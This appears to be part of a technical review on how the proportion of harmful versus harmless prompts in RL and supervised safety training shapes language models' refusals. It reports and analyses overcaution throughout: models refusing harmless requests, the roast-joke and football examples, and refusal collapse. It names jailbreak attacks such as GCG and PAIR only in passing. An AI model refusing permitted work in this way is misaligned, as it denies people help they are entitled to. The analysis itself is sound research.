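The developer sets the share of harmful prompts, but only mixed groups teach the policy when to refuse and when to answer. The effective share can be defined as the fraction of mixed groups that come from harmful prompts. The theorem's formula gives it directly, although the paper does not make this calculation. If $M_H$ and $M_B$ are the proportions of harmful and harmless groups that are mixed, the effective share is

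$$h_{\text{eff}} = \frac{h M_H}{h M_H + (1-h) M_B}.$$

The table shows five possible states of a policy, assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, eight rollouts per group and rewards that take only two values.

| Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful groups mixed | Harmless groups mixed | Effective share of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99% | 8% | 93% |
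| 90% | 90% | 57% | 57% | 50% |
| 99% | 90% | 8% | 57% | 12% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 0.8% | 99% | 0.8% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 9% |

In the first row, the policy answers many harmful requests and almost never refuses harmless ones. Although half of the prompts are harmful, they supply 93% of the mixed groups, so training pushes the policy almost entirely towards refusal. If refusals spread to harmless prompts, the harmless groups become mixed and push the policy back towards answering. By the third row, the policy refuses 99% of harmful prompts, which supply only 12% of the mixed groups. This feedback should correct moderate over-refusal if the reward penalises refusals of harmless prompts.

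Harmless prompts can therefore be useful in the set even if they contribute nothing at first. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They left out harmless prompts because the model already answered them well, so they expected almost no gradient from them. By the theorem's logic, a harmless prompt yields little gradient while the policy answers it consistently but much more once refusals appear, so leaving these prompts out also removed that later correction. After a further supervised stage that did include harmless prompts, the model complied with only 44.4% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, though it refused none of 100 ordinary requests. Because the supervised stage also changed the model, the result does not show how much of the over-refusal came from GRPO.

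The percentages in the table are probably too high, because they are calculated as if every prompt of one kind were equally likely to draw a refusal. A policy that answers 90% of harmless prompts on average may always answer nine in ten of them and always refuse the rest. Each group would then contain only answers or only refusals, and the correction would never start.

### Why collapse is hard to leave

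In the last row of the table, refusal collapse is almost complete. The policy answers a harmless prompt once in a thousand tries, so only 0.8% of harmless groups contain an answer to reinforce. In their run with 30% harmful prompts, Kim and colleagues sampled 1,400 harmless prompts three times with eight rollouts each, which made 4,200 groups. If the policy had refused 99.9% of the time throughout, only about 33 of those groups would have been mixed, though harmless prompts would still have supplied most of the run's mixed groups.

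When an answer does appear, however, GRPO gives it a large advantage. If one rollout in eight answers a harmless prompt, its advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, and each refusal gets about −0.38. In an evenly split group, each answer gets only 1. These figures follow He and colleagues, who divide by $G$ when calculating the standard deviation. Dividing by $G-1$, as some software does, gives the single answer about 2.47. A lone answer's advantage is close to the square root of the group size, so it is larger in larger groups.

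Response length reduces this effect. GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout, so each token in a 500-token answer gets 1/500 of the advantage, while each token in a 10-token refusal gets 1/10 of the penalty. The first few words usually determine whether the policy refuses, so the refusals' penalties can influence that choice more than the answer's reward does. The difference is smaller for models that reason at length before refusing.

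Collapse is also hard to reverse under PPO, because a method that learns from its own samples can reinforce an answer only after the policy produces one. PPO does have a temporary advantage when a policy has just begun to refuse a harmless prompt every time. The value model still predicts a higher reward than a refusal earns, so training discourages refusals until the value model learns to predict the lower reward.

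The KL penalty can also help the policy recover. When all the rewards in a group are equal, only the penalty and any other regularisation terms affect the policy. The reference model usually answers harmless questions, so the penalty pulls the policy back towards answering. This pull is weak at the weight of 0.001 that several teams used, but the rewards in these groups don't oppose it. Because all prompts share the same parameters, each group with mixed rewards can also make answers more likely on other prompts. Recovery from collapse is therefore slow but possible.

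### Scores that are never quite equal

The theorem assumes that a response is either safe or unsafe. Real-valued scores rarely tie, so even eight refusals of a harmless question will usually get slightly different scores. GRPO scales these differences up to full-sized advantages, which keeps the gradient from vanishing. If the reward model scores a refusal that offers some useful information higher than a blunt one, the policy may gradually become more helpful. If the differences are mostly noise, the updates will be noisy too and won't teach the policy to answer.

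The same applies to harmful prompts. Under Kim and colleagues' threshold, eight clear refusals all receive a reward of 1, so the group produces no update. If the reward were one minus a classifier's probability of harm, the same refusals might score between 0.97 and 0.99, and GRPO would continue to favour the highest-scoring ones. Harmful prompts would then keep producing updates long after the policy had learned to refuse them.

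For the same reason, one part of Markasserithodi and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit the formula. They scored compliant responses 0 and refusals from 0.55 to 1, depending on quality. The model complied with most of the disguised requests, so those groups were nearly all zeros and gave little signal, as the team reported. But they also reported almost no signal from the plainly harmful prompts, where most responses were refusals. If the scores of those refusals differed, GRPO would have produced full-sized advantages. Refusals of the disguised requests still rose from 0% to 48%, which shows that a few mixed groups can change a policy considerably.

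### What plain GRPO did in practice

The preliminary study in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts alone, with a safety reward of either 0 or 1. About half of the eight-rollout groups were entirely unsafe, so training gave no push towards safe answers on those prompts. If every prompt had an even chance of drawing an unsafe response, fewer than one group in 200 would have been entirely unsafe. The actual rate suggests that these policies almost always answered some harmful prompts and refused others.

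On the difficult prompts, unsafe responses remained common and became more varied. The researchers attribute the variety to an entropy bonus, a reward for unpredictable outputs that GRPO training often includes. When the advantages vanish, only the entropy bonus and the KL penalty are left. The paper proves that, within a set of unsafe responses that all earn the same reward, the best policy under these two terms is

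$$\pi^*(y \mid q) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_H},$$

where $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ are the weights on the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. The paper sets both to 1, so α is 0.5. If the reference model gives one kind of unsafe response 80% of the time and another 20%, the new policy gives them about 67% and 33% of the time. The responses become more varied but no safer.

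The main experiments included a plain GRPO baseline on four models. The table shows its effect on harmful responses, averaged here over three benchmarks (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak), and on refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Model | Harmful responses, before → after | XSTest refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0% → 13.0% | 0.4% → 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9% → 30.8% | 1.2% → 6.4% |
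| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% → 20.0% | 0.4% → 2.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% → 33.0% | 0.8% → 0.8% |

After GRPO, the DeepSeek 8B model refused 64 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, up from one, while Qwen3-4B still refused two. But training made Qwen3-4B less safe on average, mainly because its harmful responses on StrongREJECT rose from 8.3% to 32.0%. Across the four models, the more GRPO reduced harmful responses, the more it increased refusals of harmless prompts, though four models are too few to establish a rule. Qwen3-4B probably kept refusing few harmless prompts because training failed to make it more cautious, so its low refusal rate is weak evidence that the prompt mix was well balanced.

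The prompts behind these results are only partly known. The GRPO researchers took their training data from *ThinkSafe*, whose prompts came from SafeChain, a dataset for training reasoning models to be safe. The final set in *SafeChain* (2025) has 40,000 prompts, of which 17,888 (45%) are harmful. Half of the other 22,112 are ordinary or borderline prompts, and half are harmless requests rewritten to look like attacks. These categories come from the WildJailbreak collection, described in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), where researchers wrote harmless prompts with the vocabulary of unsafe ones to reduce over-refusal. For *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues kept only the prompts whose generated responses passed a safety classifier. This filter may have removed more harmful prompts than harmless ones, which would have lowered the harmful share. GRPO training ran for 4,500 steps with nine prompts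 each, or 40,500 draws, which is about one pass through a set of SafeChain's size.

However, the paper does not report the baseline's prompt mix or, probably more importantly, its reward. The researchers' own method used separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, which they described as a remedy for over-refusal "caused by a uniform safety objective". This suggests that the baseline scored every prompt for safety alone. Lee, Park and colleagues' GRPO baseline similarly rewarded safety, along with correct formatting, on both harmful and harmless prompts.

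With a safety-only reward, the harmless prompts in the set do little to prevent over-refusal. Answering a harmless question and refusing it are both safe, so a two-valued reward would give every response in the group the same score and produce no update. If the reward is real-valued and rates a refusal as slightly safer than an answer, the harmless prompts would even train the policy to refuse. All the useful updates could therefore come from harmful prompts even if 55% of the set were harmless. If the baseline did use a safety-only reward, its 25.6% refusal rate reflects the missing helpfulness reward and is weak evidence about the effect of a 45% harmful share.

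### One KL penalty for both kinds of prompt

Training on harmful prompts can also change behaviour on harmless ones by moving the whole policy. Kim and Kumar (2026) found evidence of this in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. They wanted a 1.5-billion-parameter model to consider harmful interpretations of a prompt in its reasoning but still give a safe answer. On harmful prompts, they rewarded harmful reasoning, up to 0.3, and safe final answers, up to 1. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpful answers. Half the prompts were harmful and half harmless, and a tenth of the harmless ones came from OR-Bench. They trained with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt and a KL weight of 0.001.

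The answers to harmful prompts soon became about as safe as the reward could make them, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful throughout training, well past the point that Kim and Kumar considered useful. On harmless prompts, the reasoning also became more harmful, and the answers became less helpful. Kim and Kumar concluded that the two kinds of prompt share one KL budget, a single limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point. Continued optimisation on harmful prompts therefore affected harmless ones and made over-refusal worse.

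GRPO's normalisation probably explains why the optimisation continued. While some answers were unsafe, the answer score varied by up to 1 and largely determined which rollouts ranked highest. Once every answer was safe, rollouts differed only in their reasoning score. GRPO scaled these differences up to full-sized advantages, even though the reasoning score could never exceed 0.3. A small reward component can therefore dominate training once the larger one stops varying.

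A shared budget explains less well why the harmless answers became worse. Kim and Kumar penalised movement rather than setting a fixed limit, so movement on one prompt doesn't use up an allowance for another. Even with a fixed limit, heavy movement on harmful prompts would keep the policy closer to the reference model on harmless ones, so the harmless answers might stop improving but would have no reason to get worse. A more likely cause is that both kinds of prompt use the same parameters, so updates that changed the reasoning on harmful prompts also changed it on harmless ones, and a KL weight of 0.001 was too small to prevent this. Kim and Kumar didn't vary the KL weight to test either explanation.

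The experiment rewarded harmful reasoning, so it does not show that ordinary safety training does the same damage. The risk should be greatest when the reward on harmful prompts keeps varying after the policy has learned to refuse, as with a quality bonus or a continuous harm score. With a threshold like Kim and colleagues', most groups of responses to harmful prompts eventually have tied rewards, which no longer move the policy. One possible safeguard is a stronger KL penalty on harmless prompts alone, which *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* uses in its own method.

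## What happens as the share of harmful prompts rises?

The calculations so far predict that a higher share of harmful prompts makes a policy refuse more, starting with the harmless prompts that look most suspicious. Few researchers have tested this directly by training the same model several times on different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues ran the most complete test, using their training recipe TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety).

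### The TARS sweep

Kim and colleagues started from Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model with no training in step-by-step reasoning. Their short supervised stage taught it to write out its reasoning before answering. They then ran GRPO separately on five sets of 2,000 prompts, containing 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% harmful prompts.

The harmful prompts came from WildJailbreak, the public content-safety dataset Aegis, and an automated search for attacks that worked on the team's own model after the supervised stage. The harmless prompts were always half ordinary and half borderline. The last column of the table shows how the mix changed among the prompts that look harmful. The paper does not give this column.

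| Share of harmful prompts in the set | Harmful | Ordinary harmless | Borderline | Harmful prompts as a share of harmful and borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 900 | 900 | 18% |
| 30% | 600 | 700 | 700 | 46% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 67% |
| 70% | 1,400 | 300 | 300 | 82% |
| 90% | 1,800 | 100 | 100 | 95% |

The total stayed at 2,000 prompts, so adding harmful prompts meant removing harmless ones. The whole-set share and the refuse-to-answer ratio therefore rose together, and the sweep can't show which of them caused a change in behaviour.

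Kim and colleagues also tried three other training methods on the same five mixes, starting from the same model. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to reproduce eight reasoned answers per prompt from DeepSeek-R1. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, they ranked eight answers per prompt by reward and formed four pairs. They also ran reinforcement learning with the same reward but no reasoning, which shows how much the reasoning contributes.

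They measured safety as the defence success rate on HarmBench's text behaviours, averaged over four attack methods. GCG and AutoDAN use access to the model's internals, while PAIR and PAP rewrite the request in ordinary language. They measured over-refusal by counting how many of XSTest's harmless prompts the model answered.

As the share of harmful prompts rose, the models trained with reinforcement learning resisted more attacks, refused more harmless prompts and produced shorter reasoning. Compliance on XSTest was highest with 10% harmful prompts and lowest with 90%. Kim and colleagues plot these results without tabulating them, so the direction of each change is clear but its size is not.

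They do give exact figures for the 50% mix under two of the attacks. With GCG, 68.65% of the TARS model's responses closed their reasoning properly. The defence succeeded in 92.79% of those and in 83.82% of the responses with broken formatting. If the 83.82% figure also refers to GCG, the overall defence success rate was about 90%, against about 82% for the supervised model. With PAIR, the overall rates were about 94% for TARS and 69–74% for the supervised model.

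In the paper's sample responses, reasoning got shorter as the share of harmful prompts rose. Asked for an Instagram post promoting an eating disorder as a way to lose weight, the TARS model trained on the 10% mix reasoned for about 450 words, the one trained on the 50% mix for about 240, and the one trained on the 90% mix for about 180. All three declined to write the post. One prompt can't establish an average, but the samples agree with the trend that Kim and colleagues report.

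Obvious requests need little thought, so short reasoning is not always a fault. The model trained on the 50% mix used an average of 290 tokens of reasoning on requests for hate speech and 457 on requests for advice that calls for a professional. The concern is a policy that reasons equally briefly about every prompt.

### Why the supervised and DPO models barely changed

Kim and colleagues report that raising the share of harmful prompts had little effect on the safety of the supervised and DPO models. They found that supervised models overfitted to prompts like those in training and generalised poorly to others.

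The difference between the methods is a plausible explanation. A supervised model copies fixed answers, so changing the share of harmful prompts changes only which answers it copies most often. A reinforcement learning policy can learn a general habit of refusing that no one demonstrated, and the share affects how much reward that habit earns.

Kim and colleagues tried to improve the supervised runs. In one variation they sampled 16 answers per prompt from DeepSeek-R1 and kept the best eight. In another they used the harmful prompts from the first supervised stage and trained for twice as long. Neither raised the defence success rate much, and the learning rate mattered more than the choice of answers or the amount of training. The supervised comparison used a learning rate ten times that of the first supervised stage, so overfitting could partly explain why the share of harmful prompts made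 little difference in that comparison.

This result does not seem to apply to supervised training in general, since the share did change behaviour in several larger supervised sweeps, described below.

### Training on harmful prompts alone

Before adopting a mixed set, Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone with the safety reward. The reward quickly rose to its maximum and response length fell sharply. By contrast, models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics usually write longer responses as they improve.

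The resulting model also refused harmless questions, including the earlier one about shooting a goal in football. In the published example, it reasoned for about 230 words, then gave an answer of about 50 words with no instructions. A model trained on the 50% mix reasoned for about 300 words, then answered the same question with eight sections of advice, totalling around 400 words. Some of the advice was poor, such as keeping the feet still while shooting.

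Kim and colleagues explain the collapse as a return to the shortest reasoning the model had seen in the supervised stage. This explains why the collapse was worse when the supervised data included examples with empty reasoning. The supervised data determined the form of the collapse, although the incentive to collapse came from the all-harmful prompt set.

The paper reports this kind of collapse only for the all-harmful run. The 90% mix produced the most refusals in the sweep, but it still contained 200 harmless prompts. With eight rollouts per prompt and three passes, they produced 4,800 scored responses, a tenth of the total. A refusal in any of these responses could lose reward, which was not possible in the all-harmful run.

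### Changing the ratio and the amount separately

Mu and colleagues separated two quantities that the TARS sweep changed together. They trained with PPO and the rule-based reward described earlier. Their ablations, which change one part of the setup at a time, used a medium-sized policy. Training it took about 0.5% as much compute as training their largest model, which was comparable in size to GPT-4.

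Mu and colleagues' default set had equal numbers of prompts for hard refusal and prompts to answer, according to human labels. In the rule-based runs, automatic labels determined the reward. These divided the 5,871 prompts into 2,537 for hard refusal, 2,855 to answer and 479 for soft refusal, or about 0.9 hard-refusal prompts for each prompt to answer. Mu and colleagues did not rebalance the set, because they wanted to keep the same prompts across runs.

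Varying the refuse-to-answer ratio showed a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Training the policy on more of the safety prompts made it safer and slightly increased over-refusal. The style of its refusals improved most.

This pattern fits the earlier cluster calculation. Changing the ratio changes the harmful fraction of any cluster of prompts that the policy can't tell apart, which can make refusing the whole cluster worthwhile. Adding more safety prompts in the same proportions keeps that fraction constant but gives the policy more training on the same decisions, which might improve its wording without changing which prompts it refuses. The slight rise in over-refusal may come from refusals spreading through shared parameters.

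Mu and colleagues also increased the number of prompts that call for a soft refusal, the sympathetic reply to someone who wants to harm themselves, because the default model handled the style of these replies badly. They describe the default number as about a quarter of the number of prompts the model should answer, though by the human labels it was closer to a fifth. Making the two numbers equal improved the style of soft refusals without harming the other safety measures.

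The soft-refusal result suggests that "harmful" can be too coarse a category for choosing a prompt mix. A policy trained on five times as many hard refusals as soft ones gets little practice at soft refusals. Adding more of a scarce response type can therefore help, even when it raises the total share of prompts that the model should not simply answer.

A balanced ratio of harmful to harmless prompts isn't enough to prevent refusal collapse. In the team's first run with human preference data, a fault in the reward model led the trained model to refuse every prompt it should have answered.

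### Safety data in supervised training

Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports the best-known study of scaling safety data. The researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples, so safety examples made up between zero and 10% of all the training data.

The paper is inconsistent about which stage of training the experiment varied. It refers to safety data in the reinforcement learning from human feedback stage, but it also describes following the recipe in its section on supervised fine-tuning, starting from the pretrained model and training for two epochs (passes through the data). The second description is almost certainly of supervised fine-tuning, so the study is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning prompt sets.

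As the researchers added safety data, the average score from their safety reward model rose substantially, and the worst responses gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed constant. They suggested this was because they already had enough helpfulness data.

The average hid a change on particular prompts. One example in the paper is a request for "hilariously spicy roasts" for a comedy roast, where friends insult the guest of honour for fun. The table gives the reward models' scores, from 0 to 1, for the responses at five levels of safety data. The share of all examples is calculated from the approximate totals above.

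| Safety data used | Share of all training examples | Response | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | Gives insulting jokes | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 1.1% | Gives jokes with a reminder to be kind | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 2.7% | Refuses, then offers mild jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 5.3% | Refuses and suggests gentler humour | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 10% | Refuses and suggests gentler humour | 0.93 | 0.38 |

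The model's response changed abruptly when safety examples rose from about 1% to 3% of the training data. Beyond that point, more safety data made this response less helpful and no safer. The paper presents the refusals as the model learning not to produce offensive content, but someone preparing for a comedy roast might reasonably call them over-refusals.

The researchers also measured false refusals with a classifier and found that they became more frequent as the safety data increased. Even with all the safety data, the model refused only about 0.05% of the ordinary helpfulness prompts. It refused much more often on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet. This agrees with the prediction that models start refusing suspicious-looking prompts long before everyday ones. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts could therefore miss the problem.

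The same paper includes a simpler comparison that did involve reinforcement learning, between a version of the model trained with adversarial prompts at that stage and one trained without them. The first got higher safety scores, with no clear decline in helpfulness scores. But the comparison covers only two versions and uses average scores from the team's own reward models. In the larger study, such averages had barely reflected the rise in false refusals.

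*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data in their supervised training mix than 70-billion-parameter models to reach similar safety. It was also harder to get both few safety violations and few false refusals from the smaller models. A developer therefore can't assume that a share chosen on a small model will suit a large one. The result is consistent with larger models separating harmful and borderline prompts more easily, as Bai and colleagues suggested about their reward models.

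### What the later sweeps add

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) fine-tuned models on 4,000 harmful requests with safe answers, plus 4,000 to 20,000 general-purpose examples, so safety data made up between 50% and about 17% of the mix. More general data preserved more of the models' general abilities but reduced the gain in safety. The share of safety data affected these models, unlike those in the supervised runs of the TARS comparison. However, the experiment measured the loss of general ability, so it does not directly show how many harmless prompts the models refused.

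Studies of models that handle images reached a similar result. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that overall trustworthiness improved with more safety data. Helpfulness data was important for balancing safety with usefulness, but the trained models still performed worse on general tasks than LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model they started from. DPO gave a better balance than supervised fine-tuning but did not remove the trade-off.

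Over-refusal can also fall on some kinds of prompt while rising on others. *SafeMol* (2026) describes safety training for a model that answers questions about chemical molecules. As the amount of safety training data increased, the model refused fewer harmless questions about hazardous molecules but more safe requests for experimental procedures. An average over both kinds of prompt could have hidden this difference. One possible reason is that the added data taught the model to distinguish safe from unsafe questions about molecules, but made it more cautious about laboratory instructions in general.

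In that case, the amount of data mattered more than its share. The model got most of its safety gain from about 2,000 extra examples, which amounted to about 0.14% of the million-scale dataset used to train the original model and about 1.35% of that dataset's examples on experimental procedures. A tiny overall share can evidently have a large effect when the examples come in a separate training stage or concentrate on a narrow kind of request.

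Self-play training makes the share harder to control. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model acts as both an attacker, which turns seed prompts into attacks, and a defender, which responds to them. A developer can choose the proportion of harmful seeds, but the attacker writes the prompts that the defender sees. In some Llama 3.1 runs, the attacker refused to write harmful prompts, probably because both roles shared the same parameters. When that happens, fewer harmful prompts reach the defender than the seeds would suggest, so the share could change during training even if the dataset doesn't.

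These studies agree that more safety data generally makes a model safer but usually makes it worse in some other way. They disagree about what gets worse, partly because they measure different things. A model can refuse more borderline prompts while its average helpfulness stays the same, and its general abilities can decline whether or not it refuses more. Most of the studies vary the safety data in supervised training, while many reinforcement learning studies choose one share of harmful prompts and keep it, as Kim and Kumar did with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

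### Moving along a trade-off curve and shifting it

A trade-off curve makes these results easier to compare. Each trained model is a point on a graph, with the percentage of harmful requests it handles safely on one axis and the percentage of harmless requests it answers on the other. The points from a sweep trace a curve. Choosing between a safer setting and a more helpful one means moving along that curve. A change that improves one measure without worsening the other shifts the curve.

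A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model in the comparison beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company's open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection AI describes this as the highest rate on harmful requests among open-weight models on the frontier. Other models on the frontier may answer more harmless requests. Because this is only one point, it also does not show how Beam would behave if trained on a different share of harmful prompts.

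The cluster calculation explains why the share mainly moves a policy along its curve. With $a$, $b$ and $h$ as before, GRPO's 50% rule for refusing a cluster can be written as

$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{1-h}{h}.$$

The left side depends on how well the policy can distinguish the prompts, while the right side depends only on the share of harmful prompts. Raising the share therefore lowers the threshold a cluster must meet before the policy refuses it, but does not make the policy better at telling prompts apart.

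In a made-up example, a policy sorts prompts into four clusters. The plainly harmful cluster contains 70% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones. The suspicious-looking cluster contains 20% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones, the mildly sensitive cluster 8% and 14%, and the everyday cluster 2% and 80%. The best policy for each share of harmful prompts would behave as follows.

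| Share of harmful prompts | Minimum $a/b$ for refusal | Clusters refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Plainly harmful | 70% | 99% |
| 30% | 2.3 | Plainly harmful, suspicious | 90% | 94% |
| 50% | 1 | Plainly harmful, suspicious | 90% | 94% |
| 70% | 0.43 | All except everyday | 98% | 80% |
| 90% | 0.11 | All except everyday | 98% | 80% |
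| 100% | 0 | All | 100% | 0% |

As the share of harmful prompts rises, the policy moves between a few fixed points, and the last step is a collapse. Real policies have many more clusters and share parameters between them, so their curves should be smoother. But the example shows why a 90% share can produce heavy over-refusal without collapse. Under this rule, at that share, the policy still answers any cluster that is more than nine times as common among harmless prompts as among harmful ones.

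Now suppose better training teaches this policy to recognise three-fifths of the harmless prompts in the suspicious cluster as safe. Those prompts move to the everyday cluster, leaving only 2% of all harmless prompts in the suspicious one. At a 30% share, the policy still refuses 90% of harmful prompts but now answers 97% of harmless ones. The old policy couldn't reach that combination at any share, so the curve itself has shifted.

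In the TARS experiments, increasing the share of harmful prompts moved the models from high compliance towards high safety. Adding reasoning shifted the curve, giving a better balance of compliance and safety on the same prompts with the same reward. Kim and colleagues also found that including borderline prompts improved the balance.

The supervised stage before reinforcement learning also mattered. When Kim and colleagues trained for six epochs at a high learning rate instead of three at a lower one, the model reasoned confidently about safety, but reinforcement learning then gave a narrower and worse range of trade-offs. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the model's responses. That explanation fits GRPO's dependence on mixed groups. A policy that produces few mixed groups should also respond less to changes in the share of harmful prompts.

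Changes to the training method can also shift the curve with no change in the prompts. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* reports an ablation on Qwen3-8B in which a component that supplies safe reference answers reduced the average safety error from 5.16% to 2.36%. Two components meant to preserve usefulness were added later, and they reduced refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts from 14.40% to 1.20%. Accuracy on reasoning tasks rose slightly, from 78.89% to 80.64%. Plain GRPO on the same model had left refusals at 2.0%, so the components that made the model safer had apparently increased over-refusal.

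Evidence from supervised training supports the same conclusion. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* found that safety examples with written-out reasoning preserved more general ability than ordinary safety examples, with comparable safety. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* presents low-rank adaptation as a way to make a model safer while preserving its performance. This method trains a small addition to the model's weights instead of retraining all of them. In both cases, changing the kind of example or update balanced safety and ability better than changing the proportion of safety examples.

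The distinction isn't perfect, because changing the share can also change what a policy learns. The model trained on the 10% mix saw only 200 different harmful prompts, while the model trained on the 90% mix saw 1,800. More varied harmful prompts might help a policy recognise attacks, and losing borderline prompts might make it worse at recognising safe requests. Shorter reasoning could also make it worse at telling attacks from safe requests. The share might therefore shift the curve somewhat while moving the policy along it, especially near the extremes.

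### How precise is the evidence?

The experiments are much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The five-point TARS sweep used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and small prompt sets. A larger model might distinguish harmful prompts from borderline ones better, as the Llama 3 results suggest, and so refuse fewer harmless prompts at the same share of harmful prompts.

Random variation is another difficulty. Kim and colleagues' curves have one point per mix and method. Mu and colleagues warn that results after reinforcement learning often vary a lot, so they averaged five checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from near the end of training. This smooths out short-term changes, but the checkpoints come from the same run, so their average can't show how much the result would change if the team repeated the run from a different random start.

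The self-play study gives a sense of how large such variation can be. On harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, two of its Llama checkpoints scored 0.808 and 0.844. The average over eight checkpoints was 0.806, with a reported spread of 0.071, about twice the difference between those two scores. If the TARS models varied as much, neighbouring points in the sweep could swap order by chance, but the overall trend across five points would be harder to explain that way.

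The test sets are also small, which limits precision. If a model answers 90% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, the standard error from the choice of prompts alone is about 1.9 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence of a real difference.

Attack results also depend on the method of attack. Under GCG, Kim and colleagues' supervised models with reasoning were safer than their reinforcement-learned models without it, but under PAIR they were less safe. Averaging over attacks gives a single curve, but the choice of attacks could change which training method appears better and how much safety a developer seems to gain by raising the share of harmful prompts.

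Both main reinforcement learning studies report their sweeps mainly as plots. Mu and colleagues' text describes the effects of the ratio and the number of safety prompts without giving the values at each setting. Their results and those of the TARS sweep can help a developer decide which way to adjust a mix, but not how many refusals to expect for each extra percentage point of harmful prompts.

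## Which harmless prompts prevent collapse?

A developer can keep the same harmful prompts and change the harmless ones, either by adding more or by choosing ones that look more like harmful requests.

### Number against likeness

By the earlier threshold formula, likeness matters far more than number. In the example where the policy confused 20% of the harmful prompts with 5% of the harmless ones, refusing that cluster paid once harmful prompts made up about 15% of the set. Suppose the developer replaces ordinary prompts with borderline ones until 20% of the harmless prompts fall in the cluster. With the same rewards, refusing pays only when

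$$h > \frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.14}{0.34} \approx 41\%.$$

GRPO ignores the size of the rewards, so its threshold rises from 20% to 50%.

Adding harmless prompts instead of replacing them gives a similar answer. Suppose a set has 3,000 harmful and 7,000 harmless prompts, and the cluster still contains 20% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Refusing the cluster gains 600 points of reward on its harmful prompts, whatever harmless prompts the developer adds.

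| Prompts added | Harmless prompts in the cluster | Reward lost by refusing the cluster | Best policy for the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 245 | Refuse |
| 510 ordinary | 376 | 263 | Refuse |
| 510 borderline | 860 | 602 | Answer |
| 10,200 ordinary | 860 | 602 | Answer |

One borderline prompt has the same effect here as twenty ordinary ones, because only one ordinary prompt in twenty falls in the cluster. If none did, no number of ordinary prompts would be enough. The table assumes that every borderline prompt falls in the cluster, but some real ones will not.

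Ordinary prompts are still necessary. In the earlier example with four clusters, the everyday cluster contained 80% of the harmless prompts and 2% of the harmful ones. If a developer replaced every ordinary prompt with a borderline one, only harmful prompts would remain in that cluster, and a policy could refuse all of them without losing reward. A policy that answers borderline questions would probably still answer everyday ones, since it uses the same parameters for both, but training would not reward it for doing so.

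Under GRPO, ordinary prompts contribute almost nothing until refusals begin to spread. Borderline prompts draw occasional refusals much earlier, so they start pushing the policy back towards answering before ordinary prompts do.

### How researchers make borderline prompts

Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench by having Mixtral rewrite harmful requests as similar but harmless ones. They started from 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, which they generated 20 at a time because larger batches became repetitive.

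The first lookalike prompts were too easy to recognize as harmless. Mixtral tended to move the crime into fiction, turning a question about stealing a car into one about stealing a car in a film, and it overused words such as "safe" and "legal". Cui and colleagues told it to avoid both habits and gave it five good examples to imitate, which made the prompts more varied. Some obvious cues remained, such as in a benchmark prompt requesting help accessing restricted data "in a legal and authorized manner". If many borderline training prompts contain phrases like that, a policy might learn to comply when it sees them, and an attacker can easily add them to any request.

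Some rewrites were still harmful, so three other models voted on the prompts, each explaining its view before deciding. When they voted against a prompt, a lightly moderated Mistral model answered it, and the prompt returned to the benchmark if the voting models judged the answer safe. This second step restores harmless prompts that contain alarming words, but it may also restore harmful ones that the small Mistral model didn't know how to answer.

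Other teams build lookalikes in pairs. *Safety for Whom? (2026)* describes prompts that keep the same named event or institution and change only the task, so that the harmless version asks for a factual explanation and the harmful version asks the model to advocate or persuade. It also puts alarming words in innocent settings, such as "attack" in the analysis of an election campaign. Adding the paired data sharply reduced refusals of harmless prompts, with or without the researchers' other training data, while refusals of the harmful versions stayed high. These results support using close pairs, but the study trained models on their own outputs without reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how a policy would respond to the pairs under a reward.

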